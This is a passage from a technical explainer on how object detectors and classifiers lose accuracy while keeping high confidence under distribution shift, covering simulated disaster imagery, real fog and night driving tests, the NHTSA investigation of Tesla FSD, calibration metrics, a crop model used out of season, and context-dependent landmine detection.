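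The camera's electronics add read noise, which doesn't shrink as the light fades. Suppose it equals 10 photons, and a pixel on dark clothing collects 100 photons in daylight. The signal is then seven times the combined noise. After the loss of 4.5 stops, the signal is less than half the combined noise. Brightening the picture afterwards amplifies the signal and the noise equally.

### Nine simulated disasters

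Researchers often test models by adding such effects to clear photographs. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich established the practice in 2019 with ImageNet-C, which tests models on a fixed set of artificial corruptions at graded severities. In the same year, Claudio Michaelis and colleagues applied the idea to object detection in driving scenes (*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*). The objects and their labels stay the same, so any change in the score comes from the added effect.

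AegisBench applies this approach to aerial search. Vinaykumar and Kamasani simulated nine conditions that occur in floods, wildfires, storms and earthquakes, each at three severities. They tested three detectors of very different design, Faster R-CNN, YOLOv11 and RT-DETR, on two datasets. The HERIDAL test set has 101 large images of wilderness, taken from high altitude, with 337 people in them. SARD has 862 smaller frames from lower-flying drones, with 1,097 people. These are the ranges of recall across the three detectors at the highest severity, with thresholds frozen on clear images:

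| Simulated condition | Recall, HERIDAL | Recall, SARD |
|---|---|---|
| None (clear images) | 0.745–0.792 | 0.879–0.891 |
| Sun glare on water | 0.614–0.682 | 0.629–0.666 |
| Standing water | 0.326–0.472 | 0.459–0.495 |
| Muddy water | 0.024–0.163 | 0.074–0.191 |
| Smoke | 0.148–0.407 | 0.303–0.391 |
| Firelit haze | 0.086–0.401 | 0.099–0.407 |
| Dust | 0.071–0.104 | 0.050–0.160 |
| Rain | 0.003–0.056 | 0.778–0.855 |
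| Motion blur | 0.000–0.003 | 0.329–0.478 |
| Low light | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The low-light setting removed 4.5 stops of exposure, which the researchers describe as dim dusk rather than darkness. No detector found a single person in either dataset. A different threshold would not have helped, because mAP@50 was at most 0.010. Two further versions of YOLOv11, trained from different random seeds, also found nobody in SARD. (Even so, finding none of 337 people is compatible with a true recall of up to about 1%, or somewhat more if the detector tends to miss everyone in the same image together.)

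The detectors differed much more in milder darkness. With a third of the light left, Faster R-CNN still found 45% of the people in HERIDAL, while YOLOv11 found 5% and RT-DETR found none. Many of the people must still have been recognisable for Faster R-CNN to find them, so much of RT-DETR's loss at this light level was due to the detector and not to missing light.

The smoke and dust images had nearly the same overall contrast (0.0475 and 0.0489 on the benchmark's scale), but YOLOv11's recall on SARD was 0.391 in smoke and only 0.058 in dust. The simulated dust was brown, patchy and grainy, while the smoke was grey and smooth, and the researchers haven't tested which of these differences matters. An image-quality monitor that measured only contrast would give the two scenes almost the same score.

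In some conditions, the frozen threshold makes the loss look larger than it is. In the muddiest water, YOLOv11 found 16% of the people in HERIDAL, a fifth of its clear-weather recall. Its mAP@50 fell only by about half, to 0.392, so a lower threshold would have recovered some of the missed people. Glare caused a more noticeable failure because it added false alarms, which rose from 33 to 655 for Faster R-CNN on SARD.

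Rain and motion blur reduce accuracy far more on HERIDAL than on SARD, probably because of how the researchers scaled the effects. They made the blur's length proportional to image size, so it was 100 pixels on HERIDAL and 16 on SARD. Most people in both datasets are between 32 and 96 pixels in size, so the blur on HERIDAL was longer than most of the people it covered. The difference doesn't show that rain or wind affects detection more when drones fly high.

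Vinaykumar and Kamasani then trained the SARD detectors on images with the two milder levels of darkness. At the darkest level, which they kept out of training, recall rose from zero to 0.121 for Faster R-CNN, 0.059 for RT-DETR and 0.188 for YOLOv11. A gap in the training data had therefore partly caused the collapse. But the same training lowered RT-DETR's recall by more than 0.03 in 17 of the 24 other simulated conditions, while Faster R-CNN improved slightly on average.

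The gain did not carry over to real night images. The researchers ran YOLOv11, with its frozen threshold, on the 300 darkest images from VisDrone, a public collection of drone photographs. It found 2 of the 759 people before the extra training and 4 afterwards. But these images show artificially lit city streets, and their pedestrians look different from the people in SARD. Without a daytime test on similar streets, nobody can tell how much of the failure came from darkness and how much from the new setting.

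The simulated levels are also not matched to measurements from real disasters, so a recall of 0.05 in the heaviest simulated dust doesn't predict recall after a particular earthquake. AegisBench applies each effect separately, whereas a flood at night brings several at once.

### How much weather a detector can take

A test at three fixed severities doesn't reveal the exact point at which a detector starts to fail. Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, looked for that point by increasing each simulated effect in steps of 2.5%. They counted a failure when the most clearly recognised object in the image changed class or its box moved too far. They then averaged the first failure over 100 images, 60 from dashboard cameras and 40 from the COCO collection. A higher percentage means that the detector tolerated more of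 the effect:

| Simulated effect | YOLOv5s | YOLOv11s |
|---|---|---|
| Darkness | 88.5% | 90.5% |
| Fog | 59.0% | 61.1% |
| Sun flare | 50.4% | 52.7% |
| Rain | 39.4% | 40.3% |
| Excess brightness | 24.0% | 25.0% |
| Shadow | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| Snow | 19.3% | 15.1% |
| Mean of all seven | 43.0% | 43.5% |

Faster R-CNN did best, with a mean of 71.9%. It withstood fog up to 70% and darkness up to 98.8%, and excess brightness never made it fail. A model from the Detectron2 library did worst, with a mean of 39.6%.

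Pettersen and Zhu suggest treating 70% fog as the limit for Faster R-CNN, but this is a poor safety limit because it is an average of the points at which the detector failed. If those points are spread evenly around the average, the detector has already failed on about half of the images by 70%. The percentages are also software settings, which nobody has matched to metres of visibility or millimetres of rain. In simulated snow, every model's confidence fell sharply at the first 2.5% and then, oddly, recovered as the snow grew heavier, so the low scores for snow may be due more to the software than to the detectors.

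Pettersen and Zhu's driving test and AegisBench measured different things, so their darkness results don't necessarily contradict each other. Pettersen and Zhu followed only the easiest object in each image, while AegisBench counted every person, most of them small, and added noise as the light fell. Cameras store brightness on a compressed scale, so removing 95% of the light, as AegisBench did, lowers the stored values by only about 76%. If the driving test scaled the stored values directly, even AegisBench's darkest level was brighter than the point at which the YOLO detectors failed on the road. Noise or target size would then be a more likely cause of the collapse in AegisBench than dimness alone. Vinaykumar and Kamasani list whether brightness or noise is responsible as an open question.

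Training on simulated weather had mixed effects on the road, as it did in the air. Pettersen and Zhu tested detectors that a student racing team had built to find traffic cones. After training on simulated weather and extra cone images, the mean first failure rose from 83.9% to 89.6%, and the improvement was large for sun flare. In snow, however, the original model tolerated 72.4%, and no retrained model exceeded 69.7%.

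Real weather conditions also occur together. Li and colleagues edited 7,481 road images to combine fog, low light, rain, falling snow and snow on the ground, giving 4,201 settings. They required an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of at least 0.65 for detecting vehicles. YOLO11s had the best score on the unedited images and met the requirement at 3,007 settings, compared with 2,266 for Faster R-CNN and 489 for RT-DETR. But in half-strength fog and the lowest light, YOLO11s was the only one to miss the requirement, scoring 0.643 while the other two scored 0.663 and 0.667.

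A good score in clear weather is some guide to performance in bad weather, but it isn't enough to tell which detector will work in a given mixture of weather effects. At 62.5% of the settings, at least one detector passed while another failed. Using one detector's weather limits to predict another's made 34.5% of the pass-or-fail decisions wrong, compared with less than 1% when the limits were measured on the detector being judged. For mixtures of three effects, a method that picked the most informative settings to test found those limits after testing an average of about 69 of the 729 combinations.

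### Real fog, rain, snow and night

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, used recorded weather instead of simulations. They trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from the driving dataset BDD100K. They then tested them, without any adjustment, on 3,134 images of fog, rain, snow and night from another dataset, ACDC. The last four columns give the relative loss of mAP@50, averaged over cars, buses, trucks and people:

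| Detector | mAP@50, clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.602 | 0% | 29% | 24% | 58% |
| YOLOv8m | 0.670 | 0% | 25% | 23% | 53% |
| YOLO11m | 0.682 | 0% | 24% | 24% | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.559 | 0% | 19% | 16% | 50% |
| DETR | 0.280 | 3% | 35% | 24% | 63% |

Fog appears to lower the detectors' scores very little, but the comparison is unreliable. Three of the five detectors scored higher in fog than in clear weather, and the table records these gains as a loss of zero. Fog is unlikely to have helped them, so the foggy scenes were probably easier in other ways. The clear images came from a different dataset, so the roads, cameras and traffic changed along with the weather. This affects the figures for night and rain too. ACDC includes normal-condition views that correspond to its bad-weather images, and these could provide a better baseline.

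The losses at night also depend heavily on a few large vehicles. The night images contain 2,000 cars and 829 people but only 57 buses and 22 trucks, and each class counts equally in the average. YOLO11m's mAP@50 fell by 54% over all four classes, but by only 27% over cars and people. It fell by 91% for trucks, based on only those 22 vehicles.

Even so, recall for people did fall, and the drop cannot be seen from the alarms. YOLOv8m found 54% of the people in the clear images and 32% in the night images, while its precision rose from 74% to 78%. The mine detector similarly became more precise as it missed more mines in the United States. The calibration error of the three YOLO detectors also stayed below 0.03 in every condition, because the measure covers only the boxes that a detector draws. At night, detectors can make confident mistakes as well as miss objects. In one ACDC scene, Li and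 colleagues found that Faster R-CNN had labelled a train as a bus with a confidence of 0.999.

Snow is partly a seasonal effect, because it can stay on the ground long after the sky has cleared. Mahin and colleagues give one figure for all snowy images, so we don't know how much of the loss comes from the white ground. None of these driving tests compares summer leaves with bare winter trees. Seasonal changes can also matter in clear weather, as when someone uses a satellite crop model out of season.

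For searches at night, Vinaykumar and Kamasani suggest thermal cameras, which do not depend on visible light. Thermal images also change with conditions, as the US Army's tests on buried objects showed. A person is warmer than most ground at night, but sun-heated rock can reach a similar temperature. A team that changes cameras still needs to test the new one at different hours and in different seasons.

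### Crashes in poor visibility

Evidence from systems in everyday use is scarcer. The main case is an investigation of Tesla by the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), uses only cameras to detect the road ahead and needs a driver to supervise it. NHTSA opened the investigation, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, in October 2024, covering an estimated 2.4 million vehicles. In March 2026 the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis, which can lead to a recall, and raised the estimate to 3.2 million.

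The allegation also became more specific and now concerns FSD's degradation detection system, the software that should detect when the cameras can't see properly. NHTSA is asking whether this system fails "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately" when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) explains why the agency upgraded its investigation of Tesla's FSD. Tesla introduced the degradation detection system when it began phasing out radar in mid-2021. NHTSA has identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect the conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. FOX 13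 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, which relays a Reuters report, states that six other crashes are under review.

The fatal crash happened in Arizona in November 2023. According to IT之家's *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入* (2026), a Chinese news report, a Tesla using FSD struck a woman who had got out of her car to help direct traffic after an earlier accident in sun glare. Tesla has since settled a lawsuit over her death.

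Tesla says it has improved the system. The company began to develop an update to its degradation detection in June 2024. By its own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In April 2025 Tesla also said publicly that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates degradation from glare. When NHTSA upgraded the case, it did not know which vehicles had the update or when they had received it. Better use of the raw sensor readings might well help with glare, but it can't restore light from a car ahead that dust or fog has scattered, as the haze equation shows.

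NHTSA's latest step on record is *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July. The agency writes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD. It asks how far FSD can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare, how long it takes to issue an alert, and which conditions it can't recognise. It also requests everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". According to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by Electrek, Tesla had until 12 August to respond. The same report says that NHTSA is examining a 2024 change that turned the degradation alert from red to yellow and removed its sound. In the letter, NHTSA asks for evidence about an alleged defect but does not conclude that one exists.

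The nine crashes aren't enough to calculate an error rate, because NHTSA has not published a count of how often FSD drove safely through similar glare or dust. NHTSA also believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have hidden other crashes. But the crashes involve the alert and the driver's reaction as well as the detector, and tests on stored images leave out the first two. A detector that recovers two seconds before impact would fail on only a few frames in such a test, but the driver may have needed a warning during those frames.

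The crash investigation also concerns different conditions from those that reduced accuracy most in the image tests. NHTSA defines reduced visibility as something the vehicle cannot clear, and notes that headlights and wipers may deal with ordinary darkness and rain. The investigation therefore provides little evidence about losses at night. AegisBench and the ACDC tests both show such losses, but their sizes differ. YOLOv11, the only drone detector that Vinaykumar and Kamasani ran on real night images, detected almost none of the people in them, whereas the road detectors lost between 22% and 34% of their clear-weather mAP@50 on cars.

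Simulated and recorded fog give conflicting results. AegisBench's heaviest smoke, which is simulated with the same equation as its fog, cut recall by at least half on SARD, while recorded fog seemed to have almost no effect on road detectors. The real fog may have been thinner, or the vehicles closer to the camera. Mahin and colleagues treat fog as a single category and give no visibility distance, so their images can't be placed on the simulation's severity scale. Crash reports can't resolve the conflict either, because they cover only journeys on which something went wrong.

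## Why can confidence stay high when the detector is wrong?

A detector calculates its confidence from the same internal scores as its answer, so whatever misleads the answer can mislead the confidence too. The last layer of a classifying network gives each class a score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores z into shares that add up to 1:

p(class k) = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K))

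With two classes, confidence depends only on the difference between their scores. A difference of 0.5 gives 62% confidence and a difference of 5 gives 99.3%, whether the "mine" and "stone" scores are 6 and 1 or −20 and −25. If a low score means a poor fit, neither class fits the object in the second case, but confidence stays high because the formula ignores how low both scores are.

Many object detectors use a sigmoid instead of softmax. It converts each class score z into a probability separately, using 1/(1 + e^(−z)). All the probabilities can then be close to zero, but the detector treats that result as background, as it would for an ordinary patch of grass. Softmax and sigmoid both express only how well the trained classes account for an input, so neither has a separate output for inputs to which the training doesn't apply.

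### How to calculate calibration error

The usual measure of whether confidence can be trusted is expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts predictions into bins by their stated confidence and finds the gap in each bin between the mean confidence and the share of correct predictions. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. Here are two invented sets of 100 predictions:

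| Mean confidence in bin | Correct, familiar ground | Gap | Correct, new ground | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 47 of 50 (94%) | 1 point | 26 of 40 (65%) | 30 points |
| 75% | 21 of 30 (70%) | 5 points | 14 of 35 (40%) | 35 points |
| 55% | 12 of 20 (60%) | 5 points | 5 of 25 (20%) | 35 points |

On familiar ground, the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.50 × 1 + 0.30 × 5 + 0.20 × 5 = 3 points, or 0.03. On new ground, it is 0.40 × 30 + 0.35 × 35 + 0.25 × 35 = 33 points, or 0.33. Accuracy falls from 80% to 45%, but mean confidence falls only from 81% to 78%.

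A low ECE doesn't make a model useful. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) points out that a model is perfectly calibrated but uninformative if it predicts the overall class frequencies for every input. On a field where one patch in 1,000 holds a mine, it would report a 0.1% chance of a mine everywhere. A low ECE can also hide large errors because it is an average and, according to *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, miscalibration under shift can vary by class, object size and image region.

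### Scores that keep growing

Many neural networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that such networks give predictions with almost full confidence for inputs far from their training data.

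The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network divides the input space into regions where every class score is a linear function of the input. If an input is scaled up far enough, it enters a region that extends to infinity, where each score rises or falls at a constant rate. Unless two classes have identical slopes, which is very unlikely in a trained network, the gap between the top score and the others keeps growing. If the gap between two classes grows by 0.5 per unit of distance, confidence is 62% after one unit and 99.3% after ten. Confidence approaches 100% even though the training data contained nothing like these inputs.

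Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all scores by a fixed number, only delays this rise in confidence. With a divisor of 2, confidence reaches 99.3% after 20 units instead of 10. Hein and colleagues also show that another type of network, which scores an input by its distance from stored examples, gives every class nearly the same probability far from the data. The runaway confidence of ReLU networks is therefore not common to all classifiers.

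This kind of extrapolation applies best to inputs that have no natural upper limit. Changing a radar's amplifier settings may make its readings several times larger than any in the training data. Switching a moisture field from fractions to percentages would have a similar effect on a model that takes metadata.

Extrapolation is a poor explanation for high confidence in fog or darkness. Hein and colleagues' theorem concerns ever larger multiples of an input, and they note that it doesn't directly apply to images, whose pixel values have a fixed range. Fog also pulls all pixels towards one shade of grey, and darkness multiplies them by a number below one. Networks can still be overconfident about unfamiliar pictures. Hein and colleagues reduced this overconfidence by adding noise images to the training data and penalising confident answers on them, which also lowered confidence on unrelated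 photographs.

### When the evidence is missing

Fog and darkness remove the evidence that a target is there. A detector learns what background looks like from everything outside the labelled boxes, including many smooth patches of water, sand or sky. If fog makes a person look like another smooth patch, the detector can classify the person as background with high confidence, because that classification fits its training examples.

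Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, describe one way a detector's confidence may stay high when it is wrong. On eight image and text datasets, they found that a network's outputs tend to drift towards a constant as its inputs become less familiar. The constant is roughly the best answer the network could give without using the input, which for a classifier means the class frequencies in its training data. In the networks they examined closely, the signal from unfamiliar inputs shrank in the later layers until the fixed numbers added at each layer mostly determined the output.

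For a classifier trained on ten equally common classes, the constant is 10% for each class, so confidence falls as it should when the inputs drift. But for a detector trained on 999 background windows for every mine, the constant would be 99.9% background, so the same drift could make the detector more certain that the ground is empty. Kang and colleagues did not test object detectors, and balancing the training examples would make the constant less extreme.

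When targets are rare, a detector can miss all of them and still be well calibrated in its high confidence that a patch is empty. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patches contain a person, and in clear weather a detector finds nine of them with no false alarms. It labels the other 991 patches empty and is right about 990, so the correct confidence in "empty" is 99.9%. In thick fog it finds nobody, labels all 1,000 patches empty and is still right about 990, so the correct confidence is 99.0%. That is a drop of less than one percentage point, although the number of missed people has risen from one to ten.

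In drone tests by Vinaykumar and Kamasani, detections disappeared as the visual evidence faded. YOLOv11 found nearly 1,000 people in the clear SARD images, but only 202 of them in the mildest simulated darkness and 8 at the next level.

Pouladi, Ahsani and colleagues (2026) tested small-drone detectors in *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog*, and missed targets also caused most of the loss of accuracy there. In their densest fog, the most distant parts of the picture kept about 3% of their contrast. Adding foggy images to the training data gave the most consistent improvement. Software that removes fog helped mainly the detectors trained only on clear images. Some information about the drones must therefore have survived the fog, but those detectors had not learned to use it.

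### Unfamiliar inputs with familiar features

A network can also discard evidence that the sensor has recorded, because it is trained to separate the classes and not to preserve other information about the input. According to *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021), the internal features of unfamiliar inputs can then coincide with those of familiar ones, a problem called feature collapse. For example, a radar model might separate mines from stones by the shape of the arch alone and discard the background texture that would have revealed wet clay. Its later layers would then receive the same numbers for wet clay as for dry sand and produce the same confidence.

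Basing confidence on distance from the training data doesn't necessarily help, because these methods often measure distance between the network's internal features. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) explains that a network can give an unfamiliar input nearly the same features as the training data, so the input appears close to that data and gets high confidence.

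Feature collapse best fits shifts in which the input looks normal, such as a new type of mine in good light. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu studied a similar case with photographs in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026). They trained classifiers to name broad categories, such as "dog" or "fungus", using some subtypes and tested them on others. On the largest dataset, the ResNet-50 network's accuracy fell from 91% to 61%, while its mean confidence fell from 93% to 82%. Across five networks, accuracy fell by 7 to 13 points on a collection of species photographs and by 29 to 40 points on the other datasets. Confidence fell by only 2 to 16 points.

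Su and colleagues measured how far each photograph's features lay from the nearest class centre, and found that unseen subtypes lay slightly closer than familiar ones. Raising the number of training subtypes per category from one to four, with the same number of images per category, reduced the extra calibration error on unseen subtypes from 31 to 23 points. A mine-detection team might therefore gain more from photographing several types of mine than from taking more pictures of one, though the study did not test object detectors.

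Features that change little when images degrade can be a sign of overconfidence. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image encoders, networks that turn a picture into features, by adding simulated cloud, sensor noise and blur to satellite images. On clean images, encoders pretrained on satellite images were as accurate and well calibrated as those pretrained on ordinary photographs. Under corruption, the satellite group's features changed less, with a mean similarity to the clean features of 0.82, compared with 0.61 for the photograph group. But the satellite group lost just as much accuracy, and on strongly altered images it was wrong with over 90% confidence for 14% of test images, compared with 6% for the photograph group. The researchers treat this as a correlation, not as proof that stable features cause overconfidence.

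These results also limit how far we can rely on the drift toward class frequencies that Kang and colleagues describe. Under the heaviest simulated cloud, mean accuracy fell to 15%, and the encoders' calibration errors ranged from 0.32 to 0.82, almost always from overconfidence. Most models had clearly not returned to cautiously predicting the class frequencies, perhaps partly because the simulated clouds added bright shapes as well as hiding the ground.

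### Objects without boxes

Missed objects have no boxes, so they do not count towards an object detector's expected calibration error (ECE). Suppose 100 people are in view. By day a detector draws 60 boxes, each with 80% confidence, and 48 are correct. At night it draws 20 boxes, each with 80% confidence, and 16 are correct. Its ECE is zero both times, but the number of missed people rises from 52 to 84. Any shift that pushes scores below the detection threshold can have this effect, whether the cause is darkness, partial burial or unfamiliar terrain.

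Real detectors come close to this example. In the road tests by Mahin and colleagues, YOLOv8m missed many more people at night, yet its calibration error improved from 0.020 to 0.014. The other two types of detector became less well calibrated at night, with the error rising from 0.20 to 0.26 for Faster R-CNN and from 0.44 to 0.58 for DETR. YOLOv8m's very low values may partly reflect the many boxes with confidence near zero that detectors tend to produce, which *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* lists as a drawback of using ECE for object detection.

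Correcting a detector's confidence scores does not recover the objects it missed. Taylor and colleagues describe two earlier studies that together support this. In one, a detector moved to a new driving dataset erred mostly by missing objects at its chosen threshold. In the other, recalibration improved a detector's confidence scores on foggy street scenes, but the fog still made it worse at locating objects.

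### A crop map in the wrong season

A model that labels every pixel can still be confidently wrong, even though it can't fail by leaving out a box. Kolluru, Shinde and colleagues (2026) tested a released version of Prithvi-EO-2.0, NASA and IBM's 600-million-parameter network, in *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model*. Its developers pretrained it on a global satellite archive, then tuned it on about 5,000 American samples. It takes three satellite images from different dates and assigns each 30-metre pixel to one of 13 classes, such as corn, winter wheat or open water.

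The researchers applied the model unchanged to 37 sites in 12 countries and compared its maps with regional reference maps. Mean accuracy was 0.65 in the United States, 0.55 in South America, 0.46 in Canada and 0.40 in Europe.

Distance from the American training data explains only part of this decline. When every class is weighted equally, the model scored lower in Canada (0.16) than in Europe (0.25). Some of the 13 classes were also too fine for the model to separate abroad. Merging three pairs of them raised accuracy by an average of 8 points overall and 19 points in Canada. Merging classes can never lower accuracy, so only the size of the gain is informative.

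Growing seasons differ between regions too. To isolate the effect of season, the researchers ran the model twice at each of eight sites, once with images from the local growing season and once with images from outside it. The place, the reference map and the year stayed the same. These are the results in and out of season:

| Site | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | Dropout entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
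| Kearney, US | 0.84 → 0.36 | 0.85 → 0.76 | 0.004 → 0.401 | 0.48 → 0.76 |
| Urbana, US | 0.76 → 0.10 | 0.78 → 0.57 | 0.027 → 0.463 | 0.68 → 1.24 |
| Wichita Falls, US | 0.69 → 0.56 | 0.66 → 0.64 | 0.030 → 0.076 | 1.05 → 1.12 |
| Dimmitt, US | 0.46 → 0.23 | 0.57 → 0.52 | 0.113 → 0.295 | 1.26 → 1.36 |
| Santa Maria, Brazil | 0.69 → 0.43 | 0.75 → 0.62 | 0.059 → 0.185 | 0.77 → 1.09 |
| Comana, Romania | 0.43 → 0.19 | 0.62 → 0.61 | 0.187 → 0.423 | 1.10 → 1.17 |
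| Thizy-les-Bourgs, France | 0.56 → 0.53 | 0.59 → 0.56 | 0.032 → 0.028 | 1.14 → 1.32 |
| Rainy River, Canada | 0.64 → 0.48 | 0.67 → 0.61 | 0.025 → 0.129 | 0.90 → 1.21 |

On average, accuracy fell by 27 points and confidence by only 7. Calibration error rose at seven of the eight sites. The exception was Thizy-les-Bourgs, where the out-of-season images were among the closest to the growing season and accuracy hardly changed. In each out-of-season scene, the model labelled between 12% and 51% of the pixels wrongly with at least 50% confidence. At Kearney, it assigned 39% of the scene to the class "other" with a mean confidence of 77%, and almost all of those labels were wrong. The older, smaller version of Prithvi gave the same class a mean confidence of 46%.

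Out of season, the model kept only 12% to 19% of its in-season F1 score on crop classes, but 66% to 93% on land-cover classes such as water. Crops differ mainly in how they change over the growing season, so images from other months lack the evidence needed to tell them apart. The model must still assign one of its 13 classes, and bare fields probably resemble land that was labelled fallow in the training data. At Urbana, it labelled 28% of the scene as fallow or idle, almost all of it wrongly. The images may have looked quite similar to the training images, even though the same appearance now corresponded to different classes. The model's design allows dates and coordinates as inputs, but its developers left them out when they tuned it for crops, so it had no direct information about the season.

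The last column of the table comes from Monte Carlo dropout. The researchers ran the model 20 times on each scene, each time switching off a random 10% of the units in its final part. They then averaged the class probabilities and calculated the entropy, which is zero if one class has all the probability and 2.56 if all 13 classes are equally likely. Entropy rose out of season at all eight sites, including Thizy-les-Bourgs, where the shift was mild.

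Kolluru and colleagues conclude that dropout entropy revealed the problem where ordinary confidence did not, but they held ordinary confidence to a stricter standard. Entropy only had to rise, while ordinary confidence had to fall as far as accuracy did. Ordinary confidence did fall at all eight sites, so by the standard used for entropy it revealed the problem too.

A fixed alarm threshold would have worked badly with either measure, because Kearney's out-of-season entropy was lower than the in-season entropy at six of the other seven sites. The size of the rise in entropy was also a poor guide to the loss of accuracy. Entropy rose by 0.17 at Thizy-les-Bourgs, where accuracy fell by 3 points, but by only 0.06 at Comana, where accuracy fell by 24 points. The dropout applied only to the final part of the network, so it could not reveal uncertainty in the earlier layers.

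### When confidence does fall

Confidence often falls when conditions change, though usually by less than accuracy, and it falls further when the image is visibly damaged. Su and colleagues compared unseen subtypes with blur, noise and other simulated damage, adjusting the severity of the damage until it reduced accuracy as much as the unseen subtypes did, by about 28 points on average. Confidence fell by 17 points for the damaged images and by 10 for the unseen subtypes. A detector's confidence may therefore give more warning of errors in a dust storm than when an unfamiliar type of mine appears on a clear day.

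Ovadia and colleagues showed in 2019 that calibration on familiar data doesn't carry over to shifted data. They applied 80 combinations of distortion and severity to two image collections and compared several ways of estimating uncertainty. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortions grew. Temperature scaling, with the divisor fitted to clean images, worked well for small shifts but left large calibration errors for severe ones. Ensembles, which average the outputs of separately trained networks, did best under severe shift, and five networks gave most of the benefit.

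Later studies found similar results for temperature scaling. In tests by Su and colleagues, it reduced ResNet-50's calibration error on unseen subtypes by 18% to 57%, but the error remained far higher than on familiar ones. A divisor fitted to the unseen subtypes would have closed most of the gap, but a team would need labelled examples from the new conditions to find it. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, a 2025 comparison of five training methods and ten corrections applied after training, still describes calibration under shift as largely under-studied.

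The evidence on ensembles is less consistent. Lehmann and colleagues found that averaging five models did not prevent the loss of calibration on corrupted satellite images. But their five models were small final layers that all used the same frozen encoder, whereas Ovadia and colleagues trained whole networks separately. If the shared encoder discards the signs of cloud or noise, none of the five final layers can recover them.

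## What happens when a model is told its conditions?

The crop model that failed out of season was not given dates. Builders of preconditioned models supply this kind of information, such as soil moisture or air temperature, in the hope that it will help the model interpret ambiguous images. The extra input can raise accuracy in conditions like those in the training data, but it also adds a new way to fail, because the metadata can be wrong or unlike the training data even when the image is good.

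### How metadata enters a model

The simplest method is to join the metadata to the image features. One network turns the image into a list of numbers, another does the same with the metadata, and the final layers take both lists as input. These layers can learn, for example, that a faint warm patch is more likely to be a buried object on a sunny day than after rain, but they can also learn to ignore the metadata.

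Engineers can instead let the metadata scale the image features. If h is one feature and m the metadata, the network replaces h with

h′ = γ(m) × h + β(m)

where γ and β are functions that it learns in training. Researchers call this feature-wise linear modulation, or FiLM. Every later layer works with the rescaled features, so a wrong reading changes the whole calculation.

Mine-detection researchers have often sorted conditions into a few contexts, such as dry and wet soil, and trained a classifier for each. The system estimates which context it is in and averages the classifiers' answers:

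p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, c) p(c | x)

Here p(y | x, c) is the chance of a mine according to the classifier for context c, and p(c | x) is the probability that reading x comes from that context. Suppose the "dry" classifier gives a radar window a 10% chance of containing a mine and the "wet" classifier gives it 60%. If the system puts the chance of dry soil at 70%, the combined chance of a mine is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 60% = 25%.

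### Separate rules for dry and wet ground

The ranking of mine detectors can change with the type of mine, the site, the soil, the weather and the burial depth. In *Context-dependent fusion for landmine detection with ground-penetrating radar*, Frigui, Zhang and colleagues (2007) so weighted detectors by context. They pooled the features that several detectors had computed from radar data, grouped similar signatures into contexts, and weighted each detector in each context by how well it had performed there. In their initial experiments, the combination did better than any single detector.

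Ratto (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Context Learning for Buried Threat Detection*, defines a context by the physical state of the ground, not by the properties of the signature. An odd-looking mine could shift a context based on signatures, but it should have little effect on one based on the surrounding soil. Earlier researchers had looked for features that stay the same in all conditions. Ratto argues that changes in the background are useful information, because one method may work best on dry ground and another on wet ground.

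A series of studies at Duke University developed this idea. *Context-dependent feature selection using unsupervised contexts applied to GPR-based landmine detection* (Ratto, Torrione and Collins, 2010) used an algorithm to find the contexts, so nobody had to label them. *Exploiting ground-penetrating radar phenomenology in a context-dependent framework for landmine detection* (Ratto, Torrione and Collins, 2011) used radar data to characterise the surface texture and the electrical properties of the soil below. The method identified the context with a statistical test and used the resulting probabilities to combine the classifiers. On radar data collected over several years in varied weather and terrain, it separated mines from clutter better than a conventional combination of several algorithms then in field use.

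The engineer still had to choose the number of contexts. In *Contextual learning in ground-penetrating radar data using Dirichlet process priors*, Ratto, Morton and colleagues (2011) learned this number from the data. In a Dirichlet process, each new reading either joins an existing group, with a probability that rises with the group's size, or starts a new one. This improved on conventional fusion by more than using a fixed number of contexts did.

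These systems infer the context from the radar recording itself, so the context can't be out of date. But an antenna fault would distort both the inferred context and the mine's echo. The systems also have no classifier for soil that fits none of the contexts they found in training.

### A weather station beside a thermal camera

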